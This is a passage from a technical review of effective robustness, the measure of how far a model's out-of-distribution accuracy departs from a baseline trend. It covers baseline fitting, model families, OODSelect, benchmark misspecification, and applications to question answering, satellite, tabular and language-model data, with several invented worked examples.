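A greater risk is that the trend bends beyond the most accurate baseline model, which the standard error does not account for. Miller and colleagues had this problem with two CIFAR-10 models trained on extra unlabelled images. These models lie above the line on CIFAR-10.1 and below it on CIFAR-10.2. They are also the most accurate models in the testbed, so the researchers could not tell whether the extra data caused the deviations or whether the trend stops being linear at such high accuracies.

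A baseline can also contain far less independent evidence than its size suggests. Half of the 88 models that Taori and colleagues label as standard come from three designs, with 20 versions of ResNet-50, 16 EfficientNets and eight VGG networks. Related models often deviate from the line in the same direction. On ImageNetV2, five of the six plain EfficientNets (those trained without AutoAugment or the similar RandAugment) have a negative ρ, and five of the six networks in the Squeeze-and-Excitation family have a positive one.

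If every model in a baseline were included four times instead of once, the fitted line and R² would stay the same, but a bootstrap that draws models one by one would give a confidence band about half as wide, even though the copies add no information. Related models are less similar than exact copies, so the effect is smaller. If 80 models belonged to ten families of eight, and deviations within a family had a correlation of 0.5, they would give an estimate of the line's average height about as precise as one from 18 independent models.

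Checkpoints from a single training run are even more closely related, so 350 of them should not count as 350 models. They are still useful for checking the shape of the trend. To compute the confidence band, it would be better to draw whole families or training runs at random than individual models.

### Small model pools and conflicting results

*Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of 326 image classifiers by Hesse and colleagues, gives some evidence of how misleading a small set of models can be. Several of its results contradicted earlier research, so the team repeated four earlier analyses with models similar to the originals. Three of the four are about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

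| Earlier finding | Result with similar models | Result with a broader selection |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training improves calibration | Reproduced: average error fell from 0.27 to 0.09 | Calibration tended to get worse |
| Longer training harms calibration | Reproduced: average error rose from 0.04 to between 0.08 and 0.10 | Calibration improved |
| Adversarial robustness goes with robustness to corruptions and OOD data | Reproduced: correlations of 0.65 and 0.69 | No significant correlation |
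| More accurate models are worse calibrated | Not reproduced | More accurate models were better calibrated |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that small pools of models caused the disagreements. Their evidence supports this for the three findings they reproduced, but it does not separate the effect of the number of models from the effect of the kind of models. For example, the earlier work on adversarial training used three ImageNet architectures, all ResNets or wide ResNets. The broader comparison used 11 pairs of models and found only a weak trend in the opposite direction.

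Another check by Hesse and colleagues suggests that the mix of models matters more than the number. They rank models by an overall quality score that depends on the average and spread of each quality across the collection. When they recalculated those averages and spreads from five random samples of 100 models, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97, so a random third of a varied collection worked nearly as well as the whole.

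None of these analyses used effective robustness, but the ImageNetV2 results suggest a similar problem with ρ. The six plain EfficientNets average a ρ of −0.4, and the six Squeeze-and-Excitation networks average +0.3. A model exactly on Taori and colleagues' line would therefore have a ρ of roughly +0.4 against a baseline fitted to those EfficientNets and −0.3 against one fitted to the Squeeze-and-Excitation networks. The difference is small, but many published values of ρ on this test set are no larger.

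### ImageNet-only baselines after web pretraining

When Taori and colleagues built their testbed, ImageNet classifiers were normally trained only on ImageNet. Many current models are first pretrained on far larger web datasets, so the testbed's 78 standard models no longer represent ordinary practice.

There are still good reasons to keep models trained only on ImageNet as a fixed reference. If everyone uses the same line, values of ρ from 2020 and 2026 are comparable. A large ρ is also easier to interpret, because, as the Gaussian theory suggests, it points to information from outside ImageNet.

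*Interpreting CLIP* uses a fixed ImageNet baseline to compare two groups of CLIP models. Most of the models pretrained on web collections have high effective robustness, while those pretrained on ImageNet pictures with their original web captions have none. Both groups were trained with the same method, which suggests that the difference comes from the data. The paper keeps ImageNet as its reference even though it acknowledges that CLIP's advantage disappears when web pictures serve as the ID data.

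One argument for updating the baseline starts from the original definition, in which Taori and colleagues describe a high ρ as robustness "beyond what we can currently achieve with standard models". If web pretraining is now standard, ρ no longer measures this when the line is fitted only to ImageNet-trained models. A positive ρ may show only that a model was pretrained on web data, which its developers already knew. The fixed line also gives little help in choosing among pretrained models, since all of them may lie above it.

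The baseline also covers a limited range of accuracies. EVA02-B/14, which has the highest overall score in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, reaches 88% on ImageNet, higher than any standard model in the 2020 testbed. Adding newer models could partly close this gap while still fitting the line only to models trained on ImageNet alone. Hiera-B, for example, meets that condition and reaches 85%.

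An updated baseline is difficult to fit because pretrained models do not share a training set. On ImageNetV2, the 30 extra-data models in the testbed have values of ρ from −1.35 to +2.09, compared with −0.87 to +1.01 for the standard models. All five BiT networks, which Google pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, fall below the line, while the four ResNeXt networks pretrained on Instagram pictures with standard fine-tuning fall well above it. A single line fitted to both groups would describe neither well. The pretrained iWildCam models fall fairly close to one line, but they were all pretrained on ImageNet. An updated baseline is therefore likely to work best for models with the same or similar pretraining data.

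Researchers can also report both values. For a model with ID accuracy x,

ρ_fixed = ρ_updated + [β_updated(x) − β_fixed(x)].

The term in brackets is the newer group's overall advantage, and ρ_updated is what the individual model adds to it. As a rough illustration, suppose the line for extra-data models on ImageNetV2 lies 0.6 points above the line for standard models at every accuracy. The best of the four Instagram networks has a ρ of +1.6 against the standard models and would have about +1.0 against other extra-data models. The lowest BiT network would fall from −1.35 to about −2.0.

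## Re-analyses that change the models or the test data

The usual plot of OOD against ID accuracy shows fully trained models, with each model's accuracy averaged over a whole test set. Several research groups have made the same plot with different checkpoints, shifted examples or ID test sets. Some of these changes reverse the trend, so that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

### Falling trends between checkpoints

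Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals on Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour-detection task on which Miller and colleagues found no usable line. An earlier study of many datasets had found rising, vertical, flat and shapeless patterns there and elsewhere, but never a falling one. Teney and colleagues suspected that the choice of models was responsible. They built their own collection as follows:

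1. Start from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer from ten random starting points, for 1 to 10 epochs each. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers.
4. Repeat the retraining with a method that produces 24 deliberately different last layers at a time, which gives another 24,000 classifiers.

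The method in the last step adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L_classification + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of the 24 classifiers. The gradient ∇gᵢ shows which features classifier i is most sensitive to, so the penalty pushes the classifiers to rely on different features. The team chose λ = 10 because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

For nearly every starting network, ordinary classifiers that trained for more epochs had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The differences are small, and the team's close-up plots cover only about two points on each axis. The 24,000 diverse classifiers cover a much wider range and show the pattern more clearly. With some starting networks, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy and then falls, so the classifier with the best ID accuracy is not the best one for the new hospital.

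The falling trend disappears when a single plot includes only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, from all ten starting networks. The points then form a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. Researchers often make this kind of selection unintentionally when they train every model for a fixed time or keep only the checkpoint with the best ID validation accuracy.

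Selection can even produce a rising line from falling trends, as this invented example shows.

| Starting network | ID / OOD accuracy after 2 epochs (%) | ID / OOD accuracy after 10 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 70 | 92 / 67 |
| B | 93 / 76 | 95 / 73 |
| C | 96 / 82 | 98 / 79 |

Every network gains 2 points of ID accuracy and loses 3 points of OOD accuracy between the two checkpoints. Someone who keeps only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy sees just the last column, where OOD accuracy rises by 2 points for each point of ID accuracy. Each two-epoch checkpoint has an OOD accuracy 7 points above the straight line through the three models in that column (ρ = +7).

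In this example ρ works as intended, because it identifies the checkpoints that perform better under the shift. But the rising line does not justify tuning for ID accuracy alone. Miller and colleagues had suggested that a strong correlation could let developers focus on a single metric. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several, because a study that discards models with lower ID accuracy cannot find a trade-off.

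Selection does not explain every case in which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. For example, the ResNet checkpoints of Miller and colleagues stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line throughout training. Teney and colleagues consider ImageNetV2 a mild shift, and they expect ID and OOD accuracy to rise together under mild shifts. Under larger shifts, where more of the features that help on ID data become misleading, they expect OOD accuracy to fall as ID accuracy rises.

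The team also tested five other datasets, using ordinary training methods, ten seeds and every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assigning paper abstracts from another period to 172 subjects | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Telling two kinds of bird apart when the usual backgrounds are swapped | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detecting toxic comments | Trade-off with fine-tuning, almost none with frozen features |
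| WildTime-Yearbook | Classifying portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predicting hospital readmission in another period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse correlations, though Yearbook is a weak example. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is accuracy on the worst-scoring group of examples. A model can lose accuracy on that group while its average OOD accuracy rises, so these two results do not directly concern the average accuracy usually used to calculate ρ.

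The results show that falling trends occur on real data, but the team acknowledges that they don't show how common such trends are. A falling trend is also not a fixed limit, since on Camelyon17, methods that use extra knowledge about the task beat both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in the team's experiments.

The main difficulty for ρ is that OOD accuracy varies between starting networks. The team plotted the OOD accuracies from one network on a scale of 45% to 70%, and those from another on a scale of 65% to 90%. No single β can describe both well, so on Camelyon17 ρ is hard to measure as well as to interpret.

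### OODSelect: falling trends within a test set

A test set can also contain opposite trends that cancel out. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find groups of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It works in five steps:

1. Train many models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy. The team used between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark, with designs from AlexNet to recent transformers.
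2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Give example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted share of examples it gets right.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise R + λ(S − Σsⱼ)². Here R is the correlation across models between the probits of ID accuracy and selected OOD accuracy, and S is the desired number of examples.
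5. Measure R again on models that played no part in the selection.

The penalty keeps the selection close to the desired size, since a handful of odd examples would be of little interest. The fifth step guards against chance results. With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, some selection would show an inverse relationship for any fixed group of models. The team therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to tune the method and 20% for the final test.

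The table gives the largest selections for which R was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme accuracies affect it less.

| OOD test set | Selected examples | R, whole set | R, selection | Rank correlation, selection | R, same number of hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
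| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.19 |

Random selections of the same sizes have nearly the same R as the whole set. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive while R is negative. A few unusual models may account for the negative R in these two cases. The evidence is much stronger for CivilComments and the chest X-rays.

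The last column helps check whether OODSelect simply finds difficult examples. An inverse trend requires images that weaker models tend to get right and stronger ones tend to get wrong, so images that every model misclassifies cannot produce it. On the 1,000 X-rays that models most often misclassified, R was 0.00, compared with −0.93 on 1,000 chosen by OODSelect. The difference is less clear for larger sets. On the hardest 5,000 to 10,000 X-rays, R was about −0.4, so some difficult images do show the inverse trend.

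Wrong labels could also produce an inverse trend. If a cat is labelled as a dog, better models will more reliably answer "cat" and be marked wrong. Mislabelled images need not be among the hardest, so the comparison in the table does not rule out this explanation. But when the team tested zero-shot vision-language models on the selected images, R was positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Wrong labels should have penalised the better zero-shot models too, so the result fits better with a shortcut that models learn from the ID training data. However, zero-shot accuracy on medical images may be a poor guide to general ability.

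The team also looked at what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs, the selected bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rejected ones are more often centred and in daylight. The selected X-rays have a higher share of the diagnosis "Pleural Other" (68% against 61%). The share labelled "No Finding", one of the two answers in the task, is almost the same as in the whole set (39% against 38%), so the inverse trend does not come from selecting mostly one class. Attempts to describe the selections automatically with language models gave inconsistent results.

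The X-ray selection covers 77% of the test set, but better models may do worse on only some of those X-rays. OODSelect uses average accuracy over the selection, so a strong trend on some examples can outweigh a weak opposite trend on many others. For example, if accuracy falls by 10 points on 10,000 images and rises by 2 points on another 45,000, average accuracy over the 55,000 still falls slightly. R measures how consistently accuracy falls across models, not how far, so a selection with an R of −0.9 might involve a loss of only a point or two.

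These results leave the calculation of ρ intact but change what a value near zero can mean. On linear axes, with the same baseline models throughout, the effective robustness on a whole test set is exactly a weighted average:

ρ_all = q · ρ_selected + (1 − q) · ρ_rest,

where q is the selected share of the examples. With q = 0.77, a model could be 3 points below the line on the selected examples and 10 points above it on the rest, and still have an overall ρ of about zero. Refitting the line on the selection would not necessarily reveal a problem either. The new β slopes downwards, so a ρ of zero there means only that the model fails as often as others with its ID accuracy.

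### Whether the benchmarks test the right shifts

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from groups of examples to whole benchmarks. Domain generalization research tries to train models that work on data from new sources, and much of it aims to stop them from relying on spurious correlations.

Relying on such a shortcut should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Yet on many popular benchmarks, ordinary training often gives the highest OOD accuracy, and models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. The paper argues that this happens because the shifts in these benchmarks do not make the shortcuts harmful. It calls the benchmarks misspecified because they cannot test the kind of robustness researchers use them to measure.

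The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, also ties the reliability of a benchmark to the behaviour of non-causal correlations. A simple Gaussian case shows what such a condition involves. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, y = ±1, and two independent inputs:

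- The core input has mean ya and standard deviation 1 on both test sets.
- The shortcut has mean yb and standard deviation 1 on ID data, and mean yb′ and standard deviation σ′ on OOD data.

A classifier adds w times the shortcut to the core input and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracies are

acc_ID = Φ((a + wb)/√(1 + w²)) and acc_OOD = Φ((a + wb′)/√(1 + w²σ′²)).

A classifier that ignores the shortcut has an accuracy of Φ(a) on both test sets. The shift therefore exposes reliance on the shortcut only if

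(a + wb′)/√(1 + w²σ′²) < a.

The table uses a = 1, b = 1 and w = 0.5. With these values, the ID accuracy is 91.0% with the shortcut and 84.1% without it.

| Shortcut on the OOD data | b′ | σ′ | OOD accuracy with shortcut (%) | OOD accuracy without shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 91.0 | 84.1 |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 1 | 86.8 | 84.1 |
| Half as strong, three times as noisy | 0.5 | 3 | 75.6 | 84.1 |
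| Uninformative | 0 | 1 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 67.3 | 84.1 |

The second row is the kind of benchmark the paper criticises. The shift lowers the shortcut classifier's accuracy by 4.2 points, but that classifier still has the higher OOD accuracy, so a ranking by OOD accuracy places it first. In the last three rows, the classifier with the higher ID accuracy has the lower OOD accuracy.

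Effective robustness is less vulnerable to this problem than OOD accuracy is. Suppose the baseline for the second row consists of weaker shortcut classifiers, whose a, b and b′ are all smaller by the same factor. They lie on a probit line with a slope of 0.83, which gives an expected OOD accuracy of 79.8% at 84.1% ID accuracy. The classifier without the shortcut therefore has a ρ of +4.4, even though its OOD accuracy is 2.7 points lower than the shortcut classifier's in the table. But ρ cannot reveal a shortcut that works equally well on both test sets, as in the first row, where the slope is 1 and both classifiers have a ρ of zero.

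Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building future benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations.

There are good reasons to keep the existing benchmarks. They measure performance under shifts that occurred in practice, and if a shortcut keeps working under those shifts, using it may be sensible. This defence is weaker when errors concentrate in particular groups, as the OODSelect results suggest they can. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, separates two uses of benchmarks and writes that a benchmark "can guide progress without certifying readiness". ImageNetV2, for example, can be useful for comparing classifiers without establishing that any of them avoids shortcuts. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) also try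 to reconcile benchmark results with the claims of causality research in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*.

Lacking a line does not make a benchmark good, either. According to the paper, accuracy on the line disappears when its conditions hold, but the trend can disappear for other reasons. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels combined with nuisance features can reverse it. A test set with few independent examples can also scatter the points. Choosing benchmarks only because they lack a line could therefore favour poor data. Given this criticism, a ρ near zero does not show that a model is free of harmful shortcuts, though a high ρ on a benchmark with a clear line is still a real deviation from the baseline.

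### Two ID test sets instead of one

The choice of ID test set can reverse a comparison between models with different training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 to measure OOD accuracy. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was drawn from YFCC.

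Shi and colleagues therefore fit a plane to both ID accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

The differences between families then shrink. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet, the ImageNet models' average ρ on CIFAR-10.2 fell from +3.91 with CIFAR-10 accuracy alone to +0.56 with both accuracies. For CLIP models trained on LAION, a web collection, average ρ over four shifted ImageNet test sets fell from +5.96 to zero.

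Part of this result follows from the method, because the team fitted the plane to both families together. Models left out of the fit are a better test. For downloaded zero-shot CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from +22.59 to +1.30, although it was still +7.49 on ImageNet-R.

After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average effective robustness of CLIP models pretrained on YFCC rose from −0.99 to −0.25, while that of models pretrained on LAION rose from −1.29 to +2.01. The +2.01 average includes +7.50 on ImageNet-Sketch and −2.26 on ObjectNet.

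These results undermine single-test-set ρ only as a way to compare models with different training data, because its sign can then depend on an arbitrary choice. Shi and colleagues do not intend the plane to replace it for models with the same training data. Using the plane requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out many models trained on private data.

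## Effective robustness outside image classification

The definition of ρ also works outside image classification, since it requires only two scores for each model and a group of baseline models whose scores follow a trend. Researchers have since used ρ, or something close to it, for text, satellite images and tabular data. In these fields the score is often a metric other than accuracy, and it may be unclear which test set is in-distribution.

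### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 language models on 16 datasets. The models, which have between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, answered questions about passages of text. The ID test set was SQuAD, with 10,570 questions about Wikipedia articles. The OOD score was the average over the other 15 datasets, whose passages include news reports, Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles.

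The score is F1, which in this task measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "three" and the model answers "three newspapers", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

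The team fitted the baseline on logit axes to fully fine-tuned models and compared other ways of adapting a language model to the task.

| Adaptation method | How the model learns the task | Position relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Training updates all the weights and adds a layer that marks the answer in the passage | Average ρ of about zero, by construction |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | The same, with only 16 to 1,024 examples | Close to the line |
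| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | Training changes only a small share of the parameters | No clear difference from updating all the weights |
| RXF, FreeLB | Fine-tuning with techniques meant to improve robustness | Close to the line |
| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | 16 to 1,024 examples, but the model writes out its answer and needs no added layer | Above the line |
| In-context learning | One or four solved examples in the input, with no change to the weights | Well above the line |
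| Zero-shot use | Only the passage and the question | Well above the line |

These results resemble those for images, where most robustness techniques also stayed near the line and zero-shot models rose above it. Neither architecture nor size made much difference among the fine-tuned models, although the architectures also differed in pretraining data, which could have hidden an effect. A high ρ did not come with a higher OOD score. The best in-context model did about as well on the 15 shifted datasets as the model with the best SQuAD score, even though it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

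F1 complicates the comparison because it depends on how a model words its answer. Suppose the baseline has a slope of 1 on logit axes and passes through 85% on SQuAD and 60% on the shifted data. If a model at that point starts adding needless words that lower its F1 by a fifth on every dataset, its scores fall to 68% and 48%. The baseline predicts only 36% on the shifted data for a model with 68% on SQuAD, so the model's ρ has risen from zero to +12 points, even though its reading comprehension has not improved.

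Models with little or no training on SQuAD are the most likely to word their answers differently from its annotators, and this difference could explain part of their high ρ. Awadalla and colleagues found that the ρ of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 16 to 1,024. They attribute such losses to overspecialisation, but learning SQuAD's style of answer could produce the same pattern.

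The trend also varies between datasets. On New-Wiki, whose passages come from Wikipedia like SQuAD's, all the models score almost as well as on SQuAD, which leaves little room for a positive ρ. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results as passages, zero-shot and in-context models mostly lose their advantage, although the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B keep theirs. On DROP, scores climb quickly only after SQuAD F1 passes about 70, so one straight line fits poorly. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes linear, piecewise linear and V-shaped patterns on BOSS, another language benchmark.

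### Whether robustness carries over between shifts

An average ρ over 15 datasets is most informative if a model that beats expectations on one of them tends to do so on the others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this by following language models through fine-tuning. At each checkpoint t, they measured one ID accuracy and several OOD accuracies. For each OOD test set, they fitted a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and calculated the residual

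e(t) = acc_OOD(t) − f(acc_ID(t)).

This is the same subtraction that gives ρ, but the baseline is fitted to checkpoints of one model instead of to different models. A positive residual therefore means that a checkpoint does better out of distribution than that model usually does at the same ID accuracy.

The correlation between the residuals on two OOD test sets is a partial correlation, meaning the correlation that remains between the two OOD accuracies after removing the influence of ID accuracy. In the following invented example, the fitted lines are 8 + 0.7 × ID accuracy for test set A and −3 + 0.8 × ID accuracy for test set B.

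| Checkpoint | ID accuracy (%) | Accuracy on A (%) | Accuracy on B (%) | Residual on A | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 42 | +2 | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 58 | −2 | +5 |
| 3 | 80 | 62 | 60 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 73 | 68 | +2 | −1 |

The two OOD accuracies have a correlation of +0.87 because both rise as the model learns the task. The residuals have a correlation of −0.67, so checkpoints that do better than expected on A tend to do worse than expected on B. This partial correlation does not depend on the size of the residuals, and would be the same if every residual in the table were ten times smaller.

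Boglioni and colleagues used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on seven other datasets. The partial correlations showed no overall pattern. The same pair of test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

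Which model is more accurate out of distribution also depends on the test set. After fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models had similar ID accuracies, 96.1% and 98.0%. OPT was much better on SciTail, a set of science questions (76.8% against 60.7%), and OLMo2 was much better on PAWS, which contains misleading paraphrases (69.6% against 49.7%).

Some of the partial correlations are probably uninformative. On PAWS, where chance accuracy was 50%, no size of OPT averaged above 51% after training on 128 examples. Residuals in that setting are mostly noise, which would hide any real relationship with other test sets. Errors in measured ID accuracy instead inflate the correlations, because a checkpoint whose ID accuracy is measured too low by chance has residuals that are too high on all the OOD test sets.

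Results on satellite images, measured with ρ itself, are similar. Doerksen and Kerner (*EarthShift*, 2026) paired ID and OOD datasets for 11 tasks and five types of shift, including changes of place, period and sensor. They tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are pretrained on satellite data for use in many tasks. The models did around 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their architecture, size or training method. With full fine-tuning, each of the three models with the highest average ρ came first on at least one type of shift, but none on more than two.

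Doerksen and Kerner also found that the geospatial models were about as robust as general image models and even models trained from scratch, which agrees with the earlier satellite results on FMoW-WILDS. A low ρ is harder to explain because, as *RSPDBench* (2026) points out, benchmarks like EarthShift usually change several things at once. *RSPDBench* instead tests models under controlled defects in satellite products. A user choosing a model for a new sensor would do better to look at ρ for that type of shift than at the average.

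### A false line from collapsed models

For tabular data, the fitted line itself can be an artefact. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The training data and ID test set came from California, and the OOD test sets came from other places, including Puerto Rico. They trained some classifiers on the table itself and others on text embeddings, which they made by turning each row into a sentence and using a language model to convert the sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers.

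Many classifiers trained on embeddings collapsed, meaning they gave the same answer for everyone. Always answering "less than $50,000" is right for 62.0% of the people in the California test set and 89.4% of those in Puerto Rico, so the classifiers that do this all fall at the same point on the plot. In one group of 203 classifiers, 125 were at or very close to this point.

The classifiers in this group that had not collapsed showed no linear trend. R² was higher for the group than for the corresponding classifiers trained on the table, but this does not necessarily mean that embeddings make OOD accuracy more predictable. A dense cluster at one point can produce a high R² even when the remaining points show no trend, because a line from the cluster to the middle of those points accounts for much of the total spread.

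Suppose the other 78 classifiers average 80% on both test sets, with standard deviations of 2 points in California and 4 in Puerto Rico, and no correlation between the two. A line fitted to these and 125 collapsed classifiers on linear axes has an R² of 0.76, but it slopes downwards because the collapsed classifiers have lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy. A value of ρ calculated from this line would be meaningless.

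Removing models with low OOD accuracy would not help here, since a collapsed classifier's 89.4% is among the better scores for Puerto Rico. Macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight, makes the failure easier to see, because a collapsed classifier scores only 38% in California and 47% in Puerto Rico. But all the collapsed classifiers still have the same pair of scores, so R² can remain misleadingly high, as Mattioli and colleagues also found. It is safer to count how often each model gives each answer and leave collapsed models out of the fit.

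The team made the embeddings with four language models, and each produced collapsed classifiers. Seven configurations of a small neural network collapsed with all four. Test-time adaptation had strengthened the linear trend for corrupted images in the work of Kim and colleagues, but it did not do so here.

### Choosing an ID test set for language models

An ImageNet classifier has an obvious ID test set because its developers trained it for one task on one dataset. A general language model doesn't, because its developers pretrain it on a wide range of text, often without disclosing the sources, and people then use it for tasks that nobody specified in advance. For example, SQuAD is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on it, but a zero-shot model has had no such fine-tuning, though its pretraining data may include some SQuAD questions.

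Such contamination can move ρ in either direction. For example, a model with 85% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy is on the invented question-answering line used earlier, so its ρ is 0. If it has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the OOD questions, its OOD accuracy rises to 64% and its ρ to +4. If it has instead memorised the answers to a random tenth of the ID questions, its ID accuracy rises to 86.5%. The line then predicts 62.9% OOD accuracy, so its ρ falls to −2.9.

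Checking for contamination is difficult even when the training data are public. OLMo2's training data are open, but Boglioni and colleagues found such a large collection harder to search directly than they expected. They also tried two detection methods on OPT and OLMo2. Most of the results were inconclusive, although they suggested that the models had not simply memorised the test sets.

One way around the problem is to create an ID distribution by training every model on the same task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses this approach, known as train-before-test, which is meant to stop a model from ranking higher merely because it has had more exposure to the task. However, the ranking then depends on the training data, and for reasoning tasks different training sets can give the same model substantially different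 scores. The paper therefore proposes a reinforcement learning version that needs no separate training set. Another drawback for effective robustness is that ρ is measured after the extra training, which may have changed it.

Other researchers replace ID accuracy with the loss on ordinary text. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare this loss with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They note that they have no paired ID and OOD datasets. Their x-axis is the loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, even for models trained on other data.

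The fitted curve has the form

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ come from the fit. Taking logarithms of L_x − E_x and L_y − E_y turns this curve into a straight line, much as the logit does for accuracies. The trend can hold even where accuracy shows nothing. One group of models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but their losses on it still followed the curve.

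Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Model size, context length (how much text a model reads at once) and training settings such as the learning rate had almost no effect, and even switching between two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba, changed little. This matches the finding for CLIP that the data matter more than the training method. The models trained for the main comparisons had only about 420 million parameters. The study covers conventional pretraining, not the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

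Another study supports using ID loss as a control. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined whether geometric properties of a model's internal numbers predict its loss on unfamiliar data, in this case computer code. One property had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that loss, but the partial correlation after controlling for ID loss was 0.12. The study concludes that ID loss is the better predictor.

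The choice of text for the x-axis can still change which model looks more robust. Figures from Mayilvahanan and colleagues show this for two Llama models of the same size, one trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and the other on The Pile UC, a more mixed collection without copyrighted text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call their choice of text arbitrary and report that it does not affect their results, which concern the training decisions that move the curve.

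| Loss on | Model trained on C4 | Model trained on The Pile UC |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| The Pile UC | 4.05 | 2.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.29 | 3.32 |
| Benchmark questions (average) | 4.78 | 4.68 |

With C4 on the x-axis, the Pile model looks more robust, because its loss is higher on C4 but lower on the benchmarks. With The Pile UC on the x-axis, the C4 model probably looks more robust, because its loss is 1.30 higher there but only 0.10 higher on the benchmarks. The same kind of reversal led Shi and colleagues to use two ID test sets for image models. Neither model has much of an advantage on FineWeb-Edu, but a model trained on it would, and if a model's training data is undisclosed, nobody outside the developer can tell which text is neutral.

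## Following effective robustness through fine-tuning

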